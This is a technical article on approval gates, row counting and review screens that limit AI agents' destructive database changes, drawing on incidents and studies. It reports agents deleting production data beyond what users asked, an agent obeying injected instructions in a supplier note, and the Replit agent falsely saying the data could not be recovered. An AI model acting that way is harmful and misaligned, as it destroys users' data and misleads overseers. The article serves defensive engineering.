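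This is close to a case of mistaken approval. Grigorev agreed to a command that the agent had announced in the chat, but he did not answer a prompt at a gate. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said that he had been running Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. Still, a gate that showed only the command would probably have got the same answer, because `terraform destroy` was identical before and after the agent replaced the state file. Only the list of resources would have revealed the difference. Terraform normally prints that list and waits for someone to type "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command that caused the loss ran with automatic approval.

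Grigorev blames himself more than the agent. He wrote in March that his agents no longer run Terraform commands and that he reviews every plan and runs it himself. He also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and at Amazon, so any attempt to delete the database fails until someone removes the protection.

### What 290 reports add

Three well-known disasters can't show which failures are common. Zhong and colleagues gathered their 290 reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. The reports came from 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 forum threads, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in a public database of software vulnerabilities. They comprised 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

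The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output. Many reports have more than one cause, so the counts overlap:

| Cause | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls | 218 | A safeguard failed (147) or a fixed policy didn't suit the task (130) |
| The model | 168 | It chose a wrong action (130), didn't follow instructions (56) or obeyed an attacker's text (21) |
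| The user | 105 | The user had approved everything in advance (80) or saw a prompt that didn't reveal the effects (31) |

The harness may rank first partly because seven in ten reports were GitHub issues, which people open to complain about faults in a tool. The counts can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble.

Several of these failures also apply to databases. In 77 reports, a restriction on the agent's file tools didn't cover the same operation when the agent ran it through the shell. A gate on `execute_sql` has the same gap if the agent can also start `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line client. In 52 reports, a filter judged a command by its text and missed its effect, which could also happen with `npm run db:push`. Some of the 31 uninformative prompts showed short commands such as `python3 setup.py`, where approving the command means approving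 whatever code the script contains. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` has the same problem.

The 40% share of permanent losses (23% full, 17% partial) carries over less well to company databases, because they usually have backups and personal files often don't. Those backups may not help, though, since the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club also removed the visible ones.

An agent's changes are also easier to control in a database than in files. A coding agent normally runs with its user's permissions, so the operating system can't distinguish the agent's deletions from the user's. A database server can give the agent a separate account and check every statement against that account's permissions, whichever program sent it. Zhong and colleagues had to build a new filesystem to get comparable control over files.

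### The possible places compared

The three losses allow a rough comparison of where a control could have been placed. A proxy here is a program between the agent and the database that inspects each statement before forwarding it. A migration pipeline is the release process that applies changes to table structure.

| Control | Replit | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Present, no effect | Present, no effect | Present, no effect |
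| Gate on the SQL tool only | Not in the path | Not in the path | Not in the path |
| Gate on all shell commands | Holds `npm run db:push` | Holds the web request | Holds `terraform destroy` |
| Proxy before the database | Probably receives the resulting SQL | Not in the path | Not in the path |
| Migration pipeline as the only way to alter tables | Holds the change | Not in the path | Not in the path |
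| Credential without access to production | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

An instruction in the prompt takes almost no effort to add, applies to every tool at once, and may reduce the number of wrong operations that an agent proposes. But it enforces nothing, and it may not stay in the model's input. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the instruction was lost when the harness condensed a long session to make room. Crane rightly concludes that enforcement belongs in the token system and the programming interface.

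The agent's tool layer is the natural place to ask a person for approval. A gate there has the employee's request, the agent's earlier steps and the raw call, and it can wait for days because nothing has reached the database. But it misses any tool the developer forgot to include, and when a shell command runs a script, the gate receives the script's name but not its effects. Claude Code has about 150 default rules for shell commands, and GitHub's Copilot has 5,600 lines of code for its own, but both sets of rules check only the command's text. The person at the keyboard may also be able to switch the gate off, as Grigorev did.

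A proxy receives the SQL itself, even when a script or migration tool generated it, and can identify which database the statement is for. It doesn't receive the reason for the change unless the agent's software passes along the request that led to it. It receives nothing when an agent connects directly to the database or calls the hosting provider's API.

Holding a statement at a proxy can also cause problems, because the agent may already have a transaction open, and the locks from its earlier statements can block other users while the reviewer decides. A safer design returns an error at once, saves the statement and runs it in a new transaction after approval. If the agent grouped several statements in one transaction, the proxy has to save and run the whole group.

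A migration pipeline suits changes to tables because teams already review those before release, so requiring approval there adds no delay. The pipeline can also test the change on a copy of the production database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes further checks in Prisma 8, a toolkit for working with databases. Each migration specifies the database version it starts from and will not run on any other version. This would stop many migrations aimed at the wrong database, but not one meant for staging that is aimed at a production database at the same version. Madden's post promotes his company's product and reports no measurements. A pipeline also cannot stop an ordinary DELETE that the agent sends outside it, such as the one in the invented example.

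The credential is the most reliable control and the least flexible. If the agent's account can't delete from `accounts`, the server rejects the statement whether it came from a SQL tool, a script or a migration. An agent blocked on one route may try another, so a limit that holds on all routes is more useful than a longer list of forbidden commands. But a credential provides no way to send a particular deletion to a person for approval. An account with permission to delete 1,200 rows from a table can normally delete 19,800, and the server has no information about which the employee wanted.

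These strengths can be combined if only the gate has a credential that can write. In the invented company, the agent would connect with a read-only account and submit the DELETE as a proposal. A separate service would show the proposal to the administrator and, after approval, run it with its own account. If the agent tried to run the same statement from a script, the server would refuse it. The company would also have to keep other keys out of the agent's reach, including hosting tokens like the one Crane had stored, because a read-only database account does not protect against `volumeDelete`.

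### Sorting statements into reads and writes

A gate that handles SQL has to work out what kind of statement it has received. Searching the text for words such as DELETE is unreliable in both directions. A harmless query can contain the word in a comment or a customer's note, and a destructive statement can begin with a harmless one:

```sql
WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM accounts WHERE inactive RETURNING id
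)
SELECT count(*) FROM gone;
```

A valid PostgreSQL statement can start with WITH, end with a SELECT that returns a count, and still delete every inactive account.

A parser avoids these errors. It applies the database's own grammar and turns the text into a tree, in which each operation, table and predicate has its own node. The gate can then search the whole tree for anything that writes. For the invented company, the results might be:

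| Statement | What the tree contains | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT count(*) FROM accounts` | A read with a familiar function | Run |
| `UPDATE accounts SET phone = '555-0142' WHERE id = 4121` | A write to the one row with that ID | Run |
| `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive` | A deletion whose size the text doesn't reveal | Hold |
| `DELETE FROM accounts` | A deletion with no predicate | Refuse |
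| `TRUNCATE accounts CASCADE` | Empties the table and every table linked to it | Refuse |
| `ALTER TABLE accounts DROP COLUMN phone` | Removes one value from every row | Hold |
| `DROP TABLE accounts` | Removes the table and its rows | Refuse |

TRUNCATE and DROP need their own rules because they have no WHERE clause to check. Checking for a missing WHERE clause is common, and Prisma 8, for instance, can reject any DELETE or UPDATE that lacks one before it runs. This is a simple way to catch the worst accident, but it would pass the invented statement, which has a predicate with the wrong operator. It would also pass `WHERE id > 0`, which normally matches every row. The number of rows a predicate selects can be determined only from the data, not from the syntax tree.

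### Effects that the text doesn't contain

Migration commands are harder to classify because the SQL doesn't exist until the tool generates it. A push command, such as the one in the Replit case, compares the live tables with the definitions in the code and writes the statements needed to make them match. If the definitions no longer include a table or column, the tool may delete it along with its data.

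Renaming a column can delete its data. Suppose the invented company's agent changes the column `phone` to `mobile` in the code. A tool that compares the old and new definitions finds one column missing and another added, and can't determine that they are the same column. Replit's documentation warns that the data will be lost unless the user confirms the rename during publishing. At the invented company, this could delete up to 48,000 phone numbers through a command that contains neither "delete" nor "phone".

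Even a planning command can destroy data. Madden explains that earlier versions of Prisma planned a migration by replaying all previous ones in a disposable "shadow" database, which the tool wiped at the start of each run without asking. If someone entered a real database's address as the shadow database's address, planning a migration would erase the real database.

The remedy is to make the tool produce its plan without applying it, and to classify the plan. Prisma 8 gives each operation a machine-readable label (additive, widening, data or destructive), so a gate can hold for review any migration that contains a destructive operation. It should probably hold migrations with "data" operations too, since an operation that overwrites a column in every row could carry that label. The gate must apply the exact plan that the reviewer approved, because a newly generated one could differ.

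Stored functions hide their effects inside the database. A function is a named piece of code that the server keeps and runs on request, and a statement can call it in what looks like a query:

```sql
SELECT close_stale_accounts(90);
```

The query's parse tree contains a SELECT and a function name, but the function's code might delete thousands of accounts. A gate could look up that code, but the function may call others or build its SQL while it runs. Triggers, which run code automatically when a row changes, cause the same problem for ordinary updates. A practical rule is to keep a list of functions known to be harmless, such as `count` and `lower`, and treat a call to any other function as a possible write.

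### Running supposed reads in a read-only transaction

Holding every query with an unfamiliar function would soon fill the reviewer's queue, and the list of harmless functions could itself be wrong. For statements that appear to be reads, the gate can let the database test the classification:

```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;
SELECT close_stale_accounts(90);
ROLLBACK;
```

In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL rejects changes to permanent tables, including those made inside a function. If the function `close_stale_accounts` only counts old accounts, the query returns the count without review. If it tries to delete them, the server raises an error and no row changes, even if the gate had wrongly classified the call as a read. The gate can then hold the original call for approval.

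The gate has to open the read-only transaction itself and accept one statement at a time. If the agent's text included a COMMIT, the transaction would end there and any statements after it could write. The read-only restriction covers only that transaction, so a function that sends a web request or opens a second database connection can still change things elsewhere. The gate should hold calls to such functions.

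A read-only account is a useful second barrier, but it doesn't replace the read-only transaction. PostgreSQL allows a function to run with its owner's permissions, so an account that can't delete anything itself may still be able to call a function that does. The read-only transaction blocks that deletion too. A replica like the one Replit uses is stronger still, because it accepts no changes from any account. Its data can be slightly out of date, which hardly matters for most of an agent's queries but could give a reviewer the wrong count of the rows a deletion will remove from production.

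## Counting the affected rows and keeping execution to the count

A reviewer can judge a deletion by its size only if the gate supplies an accurate row count. The gate can take an estimate from the database, count the matching rows, run the statement and roll it back, or run it on a copy. These methods differ widely in accuracy and in the load they put on production.

### The planner's estimate

Before a database runs a statement, its planner decides how to find the rows, for example by reading the whole table or by using an index. To compare the options, the planner estimates how many rows each step will produce. EXPLAIN prints the plan and its estimates without running the statement. In PostgreSQL, with the cost figures left out, the result for the agent's statement might be:

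```
EXPLAIN DELETE FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive;

Delete on accounts  (rows=0)
  ->  Seq Scan on accounts  (rows=19125)
        Filter: ((plan = 'trial') OR inactive)
```

The estimate is on the scan line. The line above it shows `rows=0` because this DELETE returns no rows to the client, so a gate that read only the top line would report that the statement affects no rows.

PostgreSQL's planner estimates row counts from statistics on each column, taken from a sample of the table, and assumes that the columns are unrelated. In the invented table, 12.5% of accounts are on trial and 31.25% are inactive, so it would expect 1,875 accounts to be both. Its estimate for the mistaken statement, with OR, would be 6,000 + 15,000 − 1,875 = 19,125, which is 3% below the true 19,800. For the correct statement, with AND, the estimate would be 1,875, which is 56% above the true 1,200.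 Closely related columns produce larger errors. If every trial account had a price of zero and no other account did, the planner would estimate 750 rows for `plan = 'trial' AND price = 0`, when the answer is 6,000.

In 2015, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, compared such estimates with true counts on a database of films. They measured each error as a q-error, the factor by which the estimate differs from the truth in either direction, so estimates of 600 and 2,400 for a true 1,200 both have a q-error of 2. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (2020) reports a harder test, with 10,000 generated queries on each of four real datasets. Both sets of results below are for conditions on a single table, and the ranges cover the four datasets:

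| Test | System | Median q-error | 95th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leis and colleagues, 629 selections | PostgreSQL | 1.00 | 6.1 | 207 |
| *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* | PostgreSQL 11.5 | 1.06 to 1.40 | 15 to 78 | 1,635 to about 200,000 |
| *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* | MySQL 8.0.21 | 1.09 to 1.40 | 19 to 1,494 | 1,617 to about 400,000 |

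Most estimates are good enough to distinguish 1,200 rows from 19,800, but the bad ones look the same as the good ones. In the 2020 test, errors grew with the number of conditions in the query, so estimates for a simple cleanup statement may be more accurate than the last two rows suggest.

Row counts are much harder to estimate for statements that draw on several tables, such as one that deletes accounts with no paid invoice. Leis and colleagues found that PostgreSQL's estimates were off by a factor of ten or more 16% of the time with one join (a step that matches rows from two tables), 32% with two joins and 52% with three. *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (2025) reports an average q-error of over 68,000 for PostgreSQL at four joins, though a few very large errors probably account for most of that average.

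A fixed safety margin wouldn't solve this. The planners in the 2015 test mostly underestimated, but *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite tendency on a newer benchmark. The errors also persist. *How Out-of-Bounds Are Your Cardinality Estimates?* (Stoian, Bang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median q-error of 16.8 for Microsoft's Fabric data warehouse on one benchmark of multi-table queries, and notes that traditional planners offer no guarantees about their estimates.

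MySQL can also explain a DELETE, but its plan reports how many rows the server expects to examine rather than delete. If neither `plan` nor `inactive` has an index, MySQL must read the whole table, so the figure would be about 48,000 for both the OR and the AND statement. According to MySQL's *EXPLAIN Statement*, explaining a statement requires the same privileges as running it. An agent with a read-only account therefore can't explain its own DELETE, so the gate has to do it.

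Estimates are attractive because they are fast; the database systems in the 2020 test returned a plan in one or two milliseconds. Tabularis' *MCP Approval Gates* describes a database client that shows the plan beside each write an agent proposes. If EXPLAIN fails, as it does for a change to a table's structure, the approval window opens without a plan and the user can still approve. In *Your AI database agent needs dry-run mode*, Hansen takes the stricter view that an agent should not execute anything it can't preview. Hansen's rule seems better for bulk deletions, because a failed preview gives the reviewer less information about an operation that may be more dangerous than usual.

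### EXPLAIN ANALYZE carries out the deletion

EXPLAIN has an option called ANALYZE that adds real row counts and timings to the plan. It gets them by executing the statement, so this deletes 19,800 accounts:

```sql
EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive;
```

PostgreSQL's manual warns that EXPLAIN ANALYZE actually runs the statement, and advises putting BEGIN before a statement that changes data and ROLLBACK after it. Even people who know the system well can miss this. In *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, Johnston told PostgreSQL's developers that he had not fully appreciated the behaviour, and that the effects often become permanent at once. The developers discussed an automatic rollback, but the manual still leaves the rollback to the user.

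MySQL's EXPLAIN ANALYZE works with SELECT and with updates and deletions that involve several tables. In MariaDB, a close relative of MySQL, putting ANALYZE in front of a statement runs it, even without EXPLAIN. The gate has to classify the statement inside, because treating everything that begins with EXPLAIN as a read would let these deletions through. If the classifier missed a deletion, the read-only transaction around supposed reads would stop it.

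### An exact count

A SELECT with the same predicate gives the true number:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive;
```

The gate should build the count query itself by copying the WHERE clause from the parsed DELETE. If the agent writes the count query, it might use AND where the DELETE uses OR, and the reviewer would approve deleting 1,200 rows when the statement would delete 19,800.

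An ordinary count doesn't stop other users from reading or changing rows, and it has no side effects unless the predicate calls a function that has them. It takes as long as reading the data, which is a fraction of a second for 48,000 accounts but possibly minutes for hundreds of millions of rows. A random sample is a reasonable substitute on very large tables. In the 2020 test, samples of 1.5% gave median q-errors of at most 1.16, but the 95th percentile reached 31 on one dataset, since a small sample may contain no matching rows. This matters less for a gate, because if a predicate matches a large share of the table, almost any sample will contain matching rows.

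When a deletion uses a second table, a plain count over the joined tables can be too high. If a statement deletes every account with an overdue invoice, an account with three overdue invoices is counted three times. The gate has to count distinct account IDs instead.

The count also covers only the table named in the DELETE. For the invoices that would go by cascade, the gate needs another query:

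```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM invoices
WHERE account_id IN
  (SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive);
```

This returns 71,000. A gate can find the linked tables automatically from the foreign keys listed in the database's catalogue. It has to keep following the keys from each linked table to the next, because deleting an invoice may also delete its payments. Running all the counts in one transaction at the repeatable-read isolation level gives figures from the same moment. The counts still don't include changes that triggers make.

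### A trial run

The most complete preview on the live database is to run the statement and undo it. PostgreSQL can report what the current transaction has done to each table:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive;
SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd, n_tup_del
  FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
  WHERE n_tup_ins + n_tup_upd + n_tup_del > 0;
ROLLBACK;
```

The result would list 19,800 deletions from `accounts` and 71,000 from `invoices`, along with any writes that triggers made to other tables. A trial also exposes errors that a count can't, such as a delete blocked by a foreign key with the restrict option.

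The database carries out the whole deletion in the trial and then rolls it back. Until the rollback finishes, other users can read the affected accounts but must wait to change them, so the gate should finish the trial before it notifies the reviewer. Short limits on the statement's run time and lock waits keep a bad trial from stalling the business.

Locking can be worse in MySQL. When an UPDATE has no index to use, MySQL may lock every row it reads, including those that don't match. In a small example on BestHub, one such update locked all four records in the table and the five gaps around them. The invented company's deletion could block changes to all 48,000 accounts for as long as the trial lasts.

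ROLLBACK also can't undo everything. If a trigger sends a web request for each deleted account, the trial sends 19,800 real requests. A rollback doesn't reset sequences, the counters that generate new IDs, so the trial can leave gaps in the IDs, though these are usually harmless.

In MySQL, a trial can become permanent. Statements that change the structure of the database commit whatever transaction is open before they run, and MySQL includes DROP TABLE and TRUNCATE TABLE in its list of them. ALTER TABLE does the same:

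```sql
START TRANSACTION;
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive;
ALTER TABLE accounts DROP COLUMN phone;
ROLLBACK;
```

The ALTER commits the deletion and then removes the phone numbers, so ROLLBACK can undo neither change. MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* advises keeping such statements out of transactions. PostgreSQL can roll back most of them, including DROP TABLE, but dropping a table, even briefly, blocks everyone using it.

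### A copy or a branch

A copy of the database is the only safe place to test a structural change in MySQL. It is also useful for testing deletions that would be too slow or disruptive to try on production, and it shows how long they will take. The result is exact only for the copy, and a copy made last night leaves out accounts created today. The copy also needs the same triggers and foreign keys as production. The team should cut off the copy's network access, because its triggers could otherwise call the same billing provider that production uses.

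For the agent's statement, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it reports | Main cost | Effect on other users | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | About 19,125 accounts | A few milliseconds | Almost none | Occasional huge errors; no cascades |
| Exact count | 19,800 accounts, and 71,000 invoices with a second query | Reading the tables | Extra load, but no waiting | Misses triggers |
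| Trial and rollback | Both figures, plus trigger changes to tables | The full deletion, then undoing it | Changes to the affected rows have to wait | External effects stay; MySQL commits structural changes |
| Trial on a copy | The same as a trial, as of the copy's date | Making and storing the copy | None | Stale data; external calls |

An exact count of the affected rows in the named table and its cascades is a sensible default. A trial run is worth the extra effort when triggers have important effects, and testing on a copy of the database is worth it for structural changes and very large deletions.

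### Cascades that leave no trace

Cascades are especially easy to miss in MySQL. According to its developer, Oracle, MySQL used to handle cascades inside its storage engine, hidden from the layer that processes SQL. When MySQL logged changes row by row, its binary log didn't record the deleted child rows, so an administrator searching that log for the 71,000 invoices would find only the accounts. InfoQ (2026) reports that MySQL 9.6 moved cascades into the SQL layer, partly to improve change tracking.

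Cascading deletes could also skip triggers. Many companies use a trigger to write an audit entry for each deleted row. In an example from Oracle, deleting a parent row also deletes its child row, but the child table's trigger doesn't run and the audit table stays empty. MySQL 9.7 can run such triggers, but the setting is off by default. PostgreSQL has run them for years, according to devtake's *MySQL just fixed a 20-year-old bug where cascade deletes silently skipped triggers*.

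ISC's *MySQL cascaded foreign keys do not activate triggers* describes how this surprised a team of developers whose software relied on triggers for its audit entries. When someone deleted a shared network, the database cleared that network's name from all its subnets, but no audit entry recorded the changes to the subnets. A gate that used the audit table to check what a deletion had done would miss changes like these, so it should count the rows in the child tables directly.

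Neither a count nor a trial shows effects in other systems, such as the subscriptions that the billing provider would cancel. The team has to keep its own list of tables that feed other systems and attach a warning to any operation that changes them.

### Running only the statement that the reviewer approved

A preview describes the database at one moment, and the data may change before the reviewer answers, which could be twenty minutes or three days later. The SQL statement can change too. If the gate just tells the agent to go ahead, the model writes its next call afresh, and the new SQL might drop a condition or include another table. Hansen's rule is that the final execution must not use freshly generated SQL.

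The gate should therefore store the exact text and execute it directly. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* show how to enforce this with a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the operation's full description. The approval contains the digest of what the reviewer saw. Before execution, the program recomputes the digest and stops if the two differ.

For a database statement, the digest should cover the SQL, any values supplied separately, and the target database. In PostgreSQL it should also cover the search path, the setting that determines which `accounts` table a statement uses when several schemas have one. Even if the SQL is unchanged, a condition such as `last_login < now() - interval '90 days'` may match more accounts on Monday than on Friday, so the gate should replace `now()` with the preview time before requesting approval.

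If the reviewer edits the statement, the old checks no longer apply. Tabularis classifies edited SQL again before running it, so that a user who approved a SELECT can't turn it into an unchecked DELETE. A bulk operation also needs a new preview, since changing OR to AND makes the row count of 19,800 on the reviewer's screen wrong.

### An approval that expires and works once

UT Austin's sample approval lasts 15 minutes and contains a random token that the program accepts only once. Tabularis instead limits how long the reviewer has to answer, with a default of 120 seconds before it abandons the request. If reviewers can take days, the preview also needs an age limit. Otherwise, someone could approve Monday's count on Thursday, and the approval would still be valid when the statement ran. The simplest fix is to repeat the count when the reviewer opens the request.

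Single use prevents the repeated execution that can credit every account twice. The gate can keep its approvals in the same database, where the agent has no permission to change them, and mark an approval as used in the same transaction as the deletion:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE approvals SET used_at = now()
  WHERE id = 812 AND used_at IS NULL AND expires_at > now();
-- continue only if this changed 1 row
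DELETE FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' AND inactive;
-- continue only if this deleted 1,200 rows
COMMIT;
```

At each comment, the gate's program reads the row count from the database and sends ROLLBACK if the count is wrong. If two copies of the program try to use approval 812 at the same time, one waits, then finds the approval used and stops. If the connection fails during COMMIT, `used_at` shows whether the deletion went through. A rollback also makes the approval unused again, so after a wrong count the gate has to cancel the approval in a separate step.

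The gate should compare the preview count with the row count returned by the DELETE. If the gate instead counts again just before the deletion, the data can change in between. The returned count covers the rows the transaction has deleted and can still restore. For updates, MySQL's count normally leaves out rows that already had the new value, so it can be harmlessly lower than the preview, and the gate should compare the number of rows matched instead.

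### When 1,200 becomes 1,214

Suppose the reviewer approves the corrected statement at 1,200 rows, and the gate runs it two hours later. In that time 6 of the customers have come back and are active again, and 20 other trial accounts have become inactive. The statement now matches 1,214. What happens next depends on what exactly the reviewer approved:

| What the approval covers | Accounts deleted | Consequence |
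|---|---|---|
| The predicate, with no check | 1,214 | 20 accounts go that were not in the preview |
| The predicate, up to 5% above the preview | 1,214 | The same, because the limit is 1,260 |
| The predicate, at exactly 1,200 rows | None | The reviewer has to decide again |
| A saved list of IDs | 1,200 | 6 customers lose accounts they are using |
| A saved list of IDs that still meet the predicate | 1,194 | The 20 new accounts wait for the next cleanup |

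Requiring the count to match exactly is inconvenient, and the check can still pass when the set of accounts has changed. If accounts keep changing randomly at this rate, the set of matching accounts has only about a 4% chance of staying the same for 15 minutes. The count has about a 15% chance of being 1,200 after that time, because arrivals and departures can cancel out. So in roughly three out of four cases where the count is still 1,200, the set of accounts would be different.

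Saving the list avoids this. The gate stores the IDs at the preview and later deletes only those that still qualify:

```sql
CREATE TABLE approved_812 AS
  SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' AND inactive;

-- after approval, inside the transaction shown above
DELETE FROM accounts a USING approved_812 p
  WHERE a.id = p.id AND a.plan = 'trial' AND a.inactive;
```

The number deleted can now fall below 1,200 but can't exceed it, so the gate no longer needs an exact match. It should still stop the deletion if the number falls sharply. If only 300 of the 1,200 accounts still qualify, something has happened that the reviewer should know about.

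For customer records, approving a saved list is a better default than approving the predicate. The 20 newcomers do fit the employee's request to delete inactive trial accounts, but newcomers can also result from a fault, such as a broken job that marks active customers as inactive. In that case a predicate would delete them all, up to whatever limit the gate allows. Approving the predicate makes more sense for a routine purge of log entries older than 90 days, where a saved list would only add work.

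The list limits which accounts the operation can delete, but not which linked rows it deletes with them. If one of the 1,200 accounts gains an invoice after the preview, the cascade deletes that invoice too, so the gate should also compare the counts for the linked tables. For updates, the gate should save each row's old value or version number to detect later changes, because a reviewer who approved raising a price from $20 to $22 has not approved raising it from $30 to $33.

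### Row caps

A row cap cancels any statement that affects more than a set number of rows, regardless of what the reviewer approved. With a cap of 5,000, the agent's original statement would fail even if a tired reviewer had accepted all 19,800 deletions. The cap should count cascaded rows, because otherwise deleting 1,200 parent rows could also delete a million child rows.

A row cap has to cancel an operation that exceeds it rather than cut the operation short. MySQL allows `DELETE ... LIMIT 1200`, which stops after 1,200 rows, but MySQL's *Replication and LIMIT* explains that the order of the affected rows is undefined unless the statement has an ORDER BY clause. With this limit, the agent's OR statement would delete 1,200 of the 19,800 matching accounts. The row count would match the expected 1,200, but if the rows were chosen at random, only about 73 of them would be accounts that the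 employee wanted removed.

LIMIT can still save work. To enforce a maximum of 1,200, the gate can run the deletion in a transaction with a limit of 1,201. If the database reports 1,201 deleted rows, the statement matches too many, and the gate rolls back without having deleted the other 18,599. PostgreSQL's DELETE has no LIMIT clause, but a saved list has the same effect.

Teams often split large deletions into batches of, say, 1,000 rows, each with its own commit, so that other users don't wait long for locks. A cap on each batch gives little protection, because twenty acceptable batches add up to 19,800 accounts and a rollback restores only the last batch. The gate has to check the total before the first batch runs, and a saved list of rows then keeps later batches from including new ones.

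### MySQL's safe-updates option

MySQL's command-line client has a `--safe-updates` option, also available as `--i-am-a-dummy`. According to MySQL, it makes the server reject an UPDATE or DELETE unless the statement has a LIMIT clause, a condition on a key column (an indexed column the server can use to find the rows), or both.

The option would stop `DELETE FROM accounts`, and the agent's OR statement if the columns had no indexes. It doesn't count rows, so `WHERE id > 0` normally passes because `id` is a key, and any deletion passes if `LIMIT 100000` is added. It also rejects some careful statements. If a condition compares a text column with a number, or a very long list of IDs exceeds a memory limit, the server may skip the index and report an error.

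The option is a feature of the client, so an agent that connects through a programming library doesn't get it automatically. The gate can set `sql_safe_updates=1` on its own connection. The full option also limits SELECT results to 1,000 rows unless the query has its own LIMIT, so a gate that used the full option's settings when fetching the IDs for its saved list would receive only 1,000 of the 1,200.

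### What to log

An investigator should be able to reconstruct the decision from the log without relying on the agent. UT Austin's slides recommend a receipt that records the predicted effects beside the observed ones, and they do not count the agent's report as evidence. Such a report can be false, as it was when the Replit agent claimed that the data was unrecoverable.

For a bulk operation, the useful entries are:

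- the exact SQL and values, the target database, and the digest
- the counts for each table at the preview, with the time and the method used
- the reviewer's name, decision and reason, and the text of any edit
- the counts for each table at execution, and whether the gate committed
- the IDs of the rows affected, which PostgreSQL can return from the DELETE with a RETURNING clause

The IDs returned for `accounts` don't include the invoices deleted by cascade, so the gate has to save those before the deletion. Tabularis links every outcome to its approval number, including denials and timeouts. The log should also include cancelled executions and the reason for each. The gate has to write these entries outside the transaction, or the rollback that restores the accounts will erase them.

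## What to show the reviewer

Even when a gate holds the right statement and counts its rows exactly, the reviewer may approve a mistake if the screen leaves out the information that would reveal it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had people judge an agent's requests on four different screens to measure how much the screen matters.

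### An experiment with four screens

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent asks for approval to send the file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable. A reviewer can detect the problem only if they know what the user forbade and how the agent built the file.

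The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Each used one type of screen to decide 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960 decisions. The simplest screen showed a short description of the action, and another added the exact arguments of the tool call. The log screen also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological list of everything the agent had done. The consequence screen showed the same facts as the log screen, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect just above the buttons.

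| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct decisions | Comprehension | Median time | Workload | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 68.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 73.3% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 77.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
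| Same facts by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 80.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

Workload scores come from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean more effort. The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answered "50% sure" would score 0.25.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Participants approved 27 fewer unsafe requests with the full log than with the short description, and another 10 fewer with the consequence screen, which arranged the facts by consequence. That last difference is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen, and a few unusually careful or careless participants could account for it. After adjusting for differences between participants and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen cut unsafe approvals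 by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their model, runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the arrangement may have made no difference. The 31-point gap between the short description and the consequence screen is much larger than that uncertainty.

The consequence screen also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of this kind whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these cases.

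Applying these results to databases requires some caution. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and the participants weren't database administrators. Half of all requests were malicious, but a reviewer who sees only one bad request in a hundred may approve requests out of habit.

Still, the cost condition suggests that a fuller screen is cheap. In the experiment, the catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to 76% with the consequence screen, while the false rejection rate rose from 8% to 14%. Suppose the invented company got the same rates, with one operation in a hundred wrong, a loss of $40,000 per mistake and the other costs as before. For each operation, the consequence screen would cost about $2 more, including 35 cents for reading time, and prevent about $123 more in losses. At these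 rates, the fuller screen would pay for itself whenever a mistake costs more than about $680.

### Two screens for the same statement

A minimal approval screen for the agent's statement would look like this:

```
The agent wants to use execute_sql:

DELETE FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive;

[Approve]  [Reject]
```

A reviewer who skims it will see the words `trial` and `inactive` where they would expect them, given the request, and nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

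A fuller screen for the same statement could look like this:

```
REQUEST    "Remove the inactive trial accounts."
           Expected by the employee: about 1,200
DATABASE   Production (live customers)
SQL        DELETE FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive;

MATCHING ACCOUNTS
  13,800   inactive, not on trial
   4,800   on trial, still active
   1,200   on trial and inactive

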